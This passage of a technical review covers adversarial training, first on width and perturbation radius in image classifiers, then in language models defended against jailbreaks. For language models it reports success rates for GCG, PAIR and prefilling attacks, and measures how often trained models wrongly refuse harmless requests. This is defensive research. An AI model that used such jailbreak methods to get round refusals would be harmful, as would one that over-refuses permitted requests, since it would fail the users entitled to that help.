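*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) makes the clearest theoretical case against width. It studies a two-layer model whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only how the output combines N random features. The task is to predict a linear function of a d-dimensional Gaussian input, plus noise, when an attacker can move each input vector by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. Hassani and Javanmard let N, d and the number of examples n grow in proportion and derived an exact formula for the error under attack on new data.

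Without an attack, the error peaks when N equals n and then falls, and it is lowest when the network is infinitely wide. An attack changes this:

- With no noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the best network has a finite number of features, more than n. Beyond that number, the error rises.
- With 100 or more examples per input dimension, no noise and a radius of 0.1, the error rises with every added feature across the whole range studied.
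- With a radius of 1 or more, the error first rises with width and then falls, but it never gets below the error of a model that always outputs zero.

A radius of 1 is very large in this model, because it lets the attacker move an input far enough to change the true function's output by one standard deviation. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the true function has an average squared error of 2.63 under attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. The results at small radii are therefore better evidence about the effect of width.

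Hassani and Javanmard considered their results consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. They also explained that their results do not contradict the law of robustness, because that law covers only networks that fit the noise in their training data. A small network that leaves some training error can still be smooth.

The fixed first layer is the assumption that matters most. Extra random features give the model more ways to fit noise, but training cannot reshape them to ignore directions that an attacker could use. A related theorem by Bombari and others, which *The Price of Robustness* cites, supports this reading. They found that having many parameters is enough for a smooth fit in very wide networks that train all their layers lazily, but not in random features models. Adversarial training of image networks changes every layer, so the curse may not carry over to it.

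### Width and lost capacity

In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about width by studying how adversarial training changes a network's weights. Mean field theory treats the signals in a very wide random network as Gaussian, so a few equations can describe a whole deep network. The three researchers bounded how far an attack can move such a network's output. The bound depends on the radius, the depth, the variance of the weights and in most cases the number of inputs, but not on the width.

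Minimising this bound during training shrinks the weights. Their variance falls steadily with each step, at a rate proportional to the radius and inversely proportional to the width. Smaller weights mean less capacity, which Kumano and colleagues measured with the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. After t steps, a network with L layers of width N has a capacity of order

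L − t · L²/N

leaving out constants. Doubling the depth doubles the initial capacity but quadruples the rate of loss, while doubling the width halves that rate. A network that becomes twice as deep therefore needs to become four times as wide to lose capacity no faster than before.

The shrinking weights can also make training fail. In a deep network without residual connections, weights that are too small weaken the gradient at every layer. On MNIST, adversarial training of a 20-layer network of this kind with a radius of 0.3 failed to fit the training data at a width of 256 but succeeded at 512. Ordinary training worked at every depth and width tested. Residual networks avoid the problem in theory because their shortcuts carry the gradient past the layers with shrinking weights. This argument for width therefore does not apply to the wide residual networks used on CIFAR-10, although the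 loss of capacity affects them too.

The theory describes only the early part of training and assumes infinite width. Kumano and colleagues found that it fits well above a width of about 1,000, so the two MNIST networks are narrower than the theory strictly covers. Fitting the training data is also easier than resisting attacks on new images. However, Kumano and colleagues report that width had a significant effect on robustness after full training.

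### Later evidence on λ

Nobody seems to have repeated the sweep of λ over several widths. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a sweep for TRADES on CIFAR-10, but only with a small 10-layer residual network, so it cannot show whether the best λ rises with width. That network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was highest at λ = 9, the same value that Wu and colleagues found best for their narrowest network.

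Later work on large networks has not adopted the advice to raise λ. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used λ = 5 in TRADES for networks of every size behind its scaling laws. The generated images in its training data may reduce the need for a strong penalty, since extra images can improve stability and clean accuracy at once. If larger networks need a larger λ even with that much data, the paper's scaling laws understate how robust the largest ones could be.

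## Radius and model size in adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users get around the refusals by rewording a request or adding text to it. Adversarial training could help, but PGD cannot make small changes to text, because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. However, a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. PGD can perturb these numbers, or the activations later layers compute from them, much as it perturbs pixels.

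The radius is then a distance in the model's embedding space. Nobody can tell by looking at a perturbed embedding whether its meaning has changed, so researchers have to choose the radius by the results it gives. Typical radii are 5% to 10% of an embedding's length, while two embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart. A perturbed prompt therefore usually matches no real text, and an attacker who swaps or adds whole tokens moves well outside the radius. Training within the radius would not obviously protect against such an attacker.

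### Perturbing token embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each harmful request in their training data comes with a harmful answer and a fixed refusal. Their main method is continuous adversarial training.

1. Run ten PGD steps on the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the change to each token within an ℓ2 radius ε.
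2. Hold the changes fixed, and update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, about seven for each harmful request, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

The perturbation radius ε is set relative to the average length of each model's embeddings. The table shows results before and after training. The GCG attack uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

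| Model | Radius ε | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.1 or 0.3 | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 0.1 or 0.3 | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.05 | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 0.075 | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.05 | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

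(For the two smallest models, the main text gives a radius of 0.1 and the appendix 0.3.)

Training against embedding attacks clearly made models more robust to attacks that add text to the prompt, but less reliably to attacks that rewrite it, such as PAIR. After training, Phi-3-Mini refused a third of harmless requests and was no more resistant to PAIR. A variant whose loss penalises departures from the original model reduced the success rate of both kinds of attack to zero on Phi-3-Mini, which still answered 90% of harmless requests, so the choice of loss can matter a great deal. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little.

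Training Gemma with the same variant but without perturbations lowered GCG's success by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations were necessary. They also take far less computation than text attacks. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needs 2,570 passes through the model per adversarial example, compared with 20 for these perturbations. A Zephyr model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG completely but answered only 42.5% of harmless requests.

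The measured loss of usefulness depends on whether the test is formatted as a conversation. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than four points for every model. But researchers normally run MMLU without chat formatting, and these models refuse mostly in conversation. With chat formatting, the adversarially trained Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, and the R2D2 version refused 308.

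The paper is less helpful on the radius because its main text and appendix disagree. According to the main text, larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, as expected from the trade-off in images. In the appendix, however, Gemma's MMLU score rose from 0 to about 39% and its resistance to GCG disappeared as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weak evidence that one attack can substitute for the other, because their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

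### Perturbing hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might cover more kinds of attack. Their PGD attack changes the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the experiments on harmful requests, it acted on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own ℓ2 limit, as well as on the embeddings. They chose the limits by comparing results across a range of values.

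The table shows their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
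| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The loss in usefulness is small, but the table does not isolate the effect of the latent attacks, because it includes no Llama 3 model trained with embedding attacks alone. On Llama 2, training with embedding attacks alone already kept the success rate of every test attack below 5%, which left little room for improvement. The absolute figures also depend heavily on the program that grades the answers. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54% instead of 8.9%, although the comparison between methods was similar under both graders.

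Sheshadri and colleagues found that the right radius depends on which layer is attacked. When they used the method to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, attacks on an earlier layer needed a smaller radius, because the model failed to unlearn anything at a larger one. This resembles the failures of image networks at large radii.

A ball may also be the wrong shape for the perturbation limit, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space to even out this variation before applying the limit. In a test of removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the rescaled version removed less of it but damaged general ability less. They described the method as sensitive to the choice of layers and perturbation size, and tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

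### Later findings on the radius

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied continuous adversarial training to six models at a single radius of 0.05. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older reference model.

| Model | GCG success | Preferred to the reference model |
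|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma, 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The same radius reduced Qwen2.5's usefulness by 14 points and Mistral's by 75. One possible reason is that Fu and Wang's definition does not scale the radius to the length of the embeddings, so a radius of 0.05 may be a larger relative change for some models than for others.

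Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why embedding attacks protect against changes to the input. They studied a simplified transformer that learns a linear function from N examples in its prompt, while an attacker changes M of those examples by up to ρ each. After training at an embedding radius of ε, the model's error under attack is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · S / (s⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The singular values of the embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions; s is the smallest of them, and S is the sum of their fourth powers. A larger ε lowers this bound, but that does not justify making the radius as large as possible, because for a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's predictions, as given by the formula, shrink to zero as ε grows. The constant is comparable to the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the theory permits the same useless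 solution that large radii can produce in image classifiers.

The bound suggests that very large and very small singular values both harm robustness, so Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens them out. With the penalty, the preference rate on Vicuna rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they also cut the weight on the refusal loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which might explain much of the gain. On Llama 3, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%.

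In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) set the radius to infinity, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. Only the step size and number of steps then limit how far the attack can move an embedding. They also gave their baseline an infinite radius, so their results do not show whether an infinite radius works better than a finite one.

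They argue that the more serious gap is in the training requests. A model may refuse a request that contains an optimised attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Such rewordings can lie far from every training example, so balls of modest radius around the examples don't cover them. Hu and colleagues used a second language model to generate 1,600 varied requests and ran embedding attacks on those. They report considerably better robustness than methods with fixed datasets. Extra training images similarly improved the robustness of image classifiers.

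For attacks that add text, the length of the addition is a more natural measure of strength than a distance between embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and others (2025) found that training on short additions protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length. It also describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some text attacks to embedding-based training and takes about as long to run as embedding-based training alone.

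### Model size with and without adversarial training

Larger adversarially trained image classifiers are usually more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar trend in two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They mostly used the models as classifiers, for example to detect spam, and attacked them by adding tokens to the text.

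Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models on GCG attacks in rounds of 1,000 examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation because each round required more. Any initial advantage they had over smaller models persisted but did not grow.

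Larger models were more robust when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training on tokens added at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens came slightly earlier, while small models kept less. No model was reliably robust to tokens added at the beginning.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so attackers had the advantage. Attacking larger models took more computation, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually require less computation than attack. This prediction extrapolates from GCG-based training, and Howe and colleagues note that latent methods, which use less computation, might change the balance between attack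 and defence.

A larger model can take more computation to attack without being harder to fool, because these attacks run the model many times and each run takes more computation. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly found that, among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, larger models took more computation to attack without an equivalent gain in resistance to harmful requests.

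Both studies vary total size, which changes width and depth together, so they reveal little about width itself.

### Capacity and in-context learning

One theoretical result does concern a kind of width. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their attacker shifts the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. For a simplified transformer with attention heads of dimension m, N examples and d input values, they bound the error by

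error without an attack + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

plus a small term of order 1/N. If the middle term dominates, the tolerated radius grows as √m, so doubling the radius takes four times the capacity. The heuristic reading of the law of robustness gave the same quadratic rule for parameters. The last term does not shrink with m, however, so the bound alone does not guarantee this growth for very large m.

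The dependence on m is also largely an assumption. The proof assumes that the model's sensitivity scales as √(d/m), but the lemma it cites for this does not contain m. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked their key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but that does not test whether such an assumption is realistic.

In the synthetic experiments, m ranged from 4 to 1,024 and the tolerated radius grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Doubling m therefore raised the radius by about 37%.

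Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 real language models by mislabeling some of the examples in the prompt. They defined the safe fraction as the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, the safe fraction for Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model reached 0.60 and the 7-billion model only 0.57, which they attribute to the smaller model's greater depth.

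These figures are hard to interpret because the stated test range stops at 0.5, and a model that stays accurate in a two-class task when most of the labels are wrong is probably relying on its pretraining, not on the examples. Zhang, Zhang and Liu also conclude that a model must be good at in-context learning to be robust, but the safe fraction is defined as zero for any model below 70% accuracy without an attack. None of the experiments used adversarial training, so they do not show whether a wider language model can be trained at a larger radius.

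## Choosing the radius and the width together

Researchers have mostly studied the radius and the width separately in image classifiers, so choosing both means combining two sets of results. The order of the choices matters because the best radius for a small network may not suit a large one.

### A procedure for an image classifier

1. Fix the test radius from the attacks the classifier is meant to withstand, and keep it. Robust accuracies at different test radii are not comparable.
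2. Set aside some training images for validation. Train a baseline of moderate size, such as a WRN-28-10, with the training radius equal to the test radius.
3. Tune the strength of the robust training on the validation images. Under plain adversarial training this means the training radius, and under TRADES it means λ.
4. Enlarge the network as far as the computation allows, adding layers as well as channels, since deeper networks did slightly better than wider ones of the same size.
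5. Tune again. The best λ rose from 9 to 18 as Wu and colleagues widened their networks, so the old value is probably too low.
6. Test the finished network with AutoAttack, on test images that played no part in the earlier steps, at several radii around the chosen one. A test at one radius would miss a sharp drop just above it, like the one in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

The first step is hard when nobody can describe the attacker, but the radius still has an upper limit, because it is too large if attacks within it change what a picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the paper's best network at 8/255. From their answers, the team classed 727 images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original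 class. Leaving those out raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The customary radius of 8/255 is therefore too large for some images. A developer could run the same check on a few hundred attacked images, preferably made against a network that is already robust, because such attacks fool people more easily.

### Why tuning both the radius and λ may be redundant

Increasing the training radius ε has much the same effect as increasing λ. In the general objective of Wu and colleagues, the robustness penalty is at most λεG, where G is the largest norm of the loss gradient inside the ball. Where the loss is almost linear, the penalty is close to this limit, so only the product of λ and ε matters. For example, λ = 1.5 with ε = 8/255 gives the same product as λ = 1.25 with ε = 9.6/255.

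TRADES differs slightly because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so raising the radius by 20% has about the same effect as raising λ by 44%, from 6 to 8.6.

This is only an approximation, because the loss becomes more curved as the ball grows, and a larger ball contains perturbations that a smaller one lacks, whatever the value of λ. Still, the approximation may explain why a larger training radius helped plain adversarial training more consistently than TRADES. Searching over both settings multiplies the number of training runs and probably improves results little.

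### Robust overfitting and early stopping

A comparison of settings also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 128/255.

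| Dataset | ℓ∞, best checkpoint | ℓ∞, end of training | ℓ2, best checkpoint | ℓ2, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |

On ImageNet, training a published network further at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 lowered its robust accuracy from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%. Monitoring clean accuracy may not detect such a drop. In the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by eight points.

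The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out for validation, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy this way, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. Two kinds of data augmentation worked less well. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup ended at 50.9%. Early stopping is useful even with extra data. Adding 500,000 images raised the best checkpoint to 59.8%, but accuracy swung so much between epochs that the last five averaged only 52.9%.

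A thousand validation images are enough to detect an eight-point drop, but too few to separate settings that are nearly tied. If exactly one of two networks withstands the attack on 10% of the images, the measured difference between their robust accuracies has a standard error of about 1 point with 1,000 images and 0.45 points with 5,000. Many gains from tuning λ or the radius are no larger than that. When two settings are this close, it makes sense to choose the one with the higher clean accuracy.

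Wider networks do not seem to overfit more. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the end of training. The wider network lost 7.0 points after its peak and the narrower one lost 8.2, though this is a single pair of runs. The gain from doubling the width was 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 at the end of training, so the choice of checkpoint matters a lot. Among narrower networks, robust accuracy at the end of training rose, fell and rose again as width increased, so final checkpoints can even rank two widths in the wrong order.

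### Settings that match the gain from doubling the width

Gowal and colleagues changed one setting at a time on a WRN-28-10, using plain adversarial training at 8/255, early stopping and their combination of strong attacks. The baseline uses ten attack steps, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no weight averaging. The averaging decay in the last two rows determines how slowly old weights lose influence on the running average.

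| Change to the baseline | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Twice the width | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| 4 attack steps | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 16 attack steps | 51.31% | 58.87% |
| No weight decay | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| Weight decay of 0.00005 | 49.34% | 56.31% |
| Weight averaging, decay 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| Weight averaging, decay 0.999 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

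Leaving out weight decay lowered robust accuracy by about five points, several times the gain from doubling the width. Without extra data, any weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 gave nearly the same result. Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 16 raised robust accuracy by about half a point, which is within two standard deviations of the noise between runs.

Without extra data, weight averaging gave at least as large a gain as doubling the width, and with extra data it gave about half as much. The decay needs tuning, because 0.999 was about the best value without extra data but did harm with it. Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely to miss the best checkpoint.

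Practitioners should apply these settings before deciding a network is too small, but the settings do not replace width. The best results came from using both.

### What else can spoil a comparison

The attack used for evaluation can change which of two networks appears more robust. Gowal and colleagues trained one network on attacks that maximised cross-entropy, and another on attacks that maximised the gap between the highest wrong score and the true class's score. Under a 40-step PGD attack on that gap, the second network looked better, with 54.7% accuracy compared with 53.9% for the first. Under stronger attacks it was worse, with 48.8% compared with 50.8%. Results also depend on the implementation of PGD, as the ten-step version of Rice and colleagues found errors on about one percentage point more of the examples than the 20-step version released with TRADES.

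The best learning-rate schedule can depend on the size of the network. For the WRN-28-10 without extra data, a smooth cosine schedule gave robust accuracy 3.3 points lower than the usual stepwise cuts. For a WRN-70-16 with extra data and weight averaging, the cosine schedule was 0.2 points better.

Comparisons between papers are riskier still. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reproduced a published training method for a WRN-70-16 as closely as they could. Their network reached 59.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 63.6% originally reported, and they checked their code and settings without finding the cause. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from doubling the width in any of the CIFAR-10 comparisons above, so a fair test of width needs both networks trained with the same code.

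### What training costs

An update with K attack steps takes somewhat less computation than K + 1 ordinary updates. An ordinary backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but an attack step's backward pass takes half that because it needs the gradient only for the image, not the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues count a ten-step TRADES update as equivalent to 27 forward passes: 20 for the attack steps, one for the clean prediction, and six for the loss and the weight update. An ordinary update is equivalent to three, so TRADES takes nine times as much computation. By the same count, plain adversarial training takes 23 passes, or 7.7 times as much computation as an ordinary update.

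Doubling the width quadruples the computation per image, but training time usually grows by less, as it did for Gowal and colleagues. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one TRADES run took about 12 GPU hours for a WRN-34-1, 20 for a WRN-34-5 and 32 for a WRN-34-10. The increase is probably this small because narrow networks leave part of the GPU idle. Debenedetti and colleagues report that 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES on a large wide residual network took more than 16 days on four GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU hours for a single setting of λ.

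They also trained 320 CIFAR-10 models of different sizes and settings, and fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01, so a hundred times the computation would raise it from 55% to only about 58%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because their runs used at most a million generated images and did not match the best published results.

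### Spending four times the computation

Suppose a developer has trained a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on 10 million generated CIFAR-10 images with ten attack steps, and can now afford four times the computation. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the options. For a network with N parameters that trains on D generated images, each seen once, the law predicts

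loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 7.53/D^0.23 + 0.561

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

for images from their best generator. The computation is about 7,822 × N × D operations, so quadrupling either N or D uses the whole budget. Accuracy here means accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

| Use of the budget | Parameters | Images | Attack steps | Predicted robust accuracy |
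|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79 million | 10 million | 10 | 63.5% |
| Twice the width | 316 million | 10 million | 10 | 65.3% |
| Four times the images | 79 million | 40 million | 10 | 67.2% |
| Twice the parameters and images | 158 million | 20 million | 10 | 66.5% |
| More attack steps | 79 million | 10 million | 50 | Perhaps 64% to 64.5% |

The law does not cover attack steps, so the last row is a guess based on the half point that Gowal and colleagues gained from taking 16 steps. They saw no significant improvement from taking more than 16.

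Adding images helps more than widening the network here because the network is already large for the amount of data. With these constants, extra computation is better used on more images until the network trains on roughly 250 million of them. Beyond that, parameters and images should grow at about the same rate, so four times the computation allows twice as many of each. Doubling the parameters takes 1.4 times the width.

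The prediction for 40 million images is a little optimistic. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded from the fit the runs that trained networks under 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because those networks did worse than the formula predicted. But including those runs barely changes the constants, and a comparison of two trained networks supports the same conclusion. With the same total computation, a WRN-82-8 reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, while the earlier WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, which had more than three times as many parameters, reached 70.7%. Better generated images may account for part of that difference.

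The example assumes a supply of new images. Debenedetti and colleagues treat the computation for generating them as negligible because many training runs can share one set, but a good generator may not exist for a specialised kind of image. Without new images, a larger network is a better use of computation than longer training. When Gowal and colleagues doubled training from 200 to 400 epochs without extra data, robust accuracy fell from 50.8% to 50.2%. Doubling the width raised robust accuracy by about a point.

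### When deployment needs a small network

A phone or a camera may not be able to run the network that the training budget allows. One solution is to train a smaller network for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the parameters of an optimally sized network, and adding enough images to keep the loss the same, takes only about 10% more training computation. By their formula, halving the width, which leaves a quarter of the parameters, takes nearly eight times as many images and about twice the total computation. Very small networks would need even more, since they perform worse than the formula predicts on large datasets.

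A better network shape can also save parameters. Huang and colleagues found this by narrowing the last stage, and Ye and colleagues found it by adding channels during training.

Pruning and distillation both produce a smaller network from a large robust one. Pruning removes weights or whole channels and usually retrains what remains. Distillation trains a small network to match the large network's predictions, and for robustness it needs to match them on attacked images as well as clean ones. The law of robustness limits compression, which suggests modest expectations for both methods. Either should at least beat a small network trained directly with the same total computation. The compressed network also needs its own AutoAttack test, because clean accuracy does not show whether it is still robust.

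### Experiments that vary both radius and width

Direct evidence on how the radius and width interact is scarce. Gowal et al., Huang et al. and Wu et al. all varied width on CIFAR-10, but only at a radius of 8/255. The closest results come from Liu et al., who saw training fail at large radii in narrow networks, and de Jorge et al., who saw it fail at large radii in a wide one. These results do not show which width is best at a given radius.

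*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) treats the interaction between radius and width as an open question. Its guarantee on test error gets weaker as the network gets wider. The paper proposes experiments to test whether extra width weakens the guarantee more when the radius is larger, and how well a network of a given width can approximate a robust solution as the radius changes.

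Such an experiment would take a modest amount of compute. At the training times of Wu and colleagues, their three widths take 64 GPU hours for one radius and one λ, so a grid of four radii and three values of λ would take about 770. Debenedetti and colleagues used more than 10,000 for their 320 models. Without that grid, the best width at 8/255 is only a starting point for 16/255. Under the heuristic reading of the law of robustness, the larger radius would need four times the parameters, or twice the width, but a developer would have to repeat the tuning at that radius to find out whether the extra width helps.
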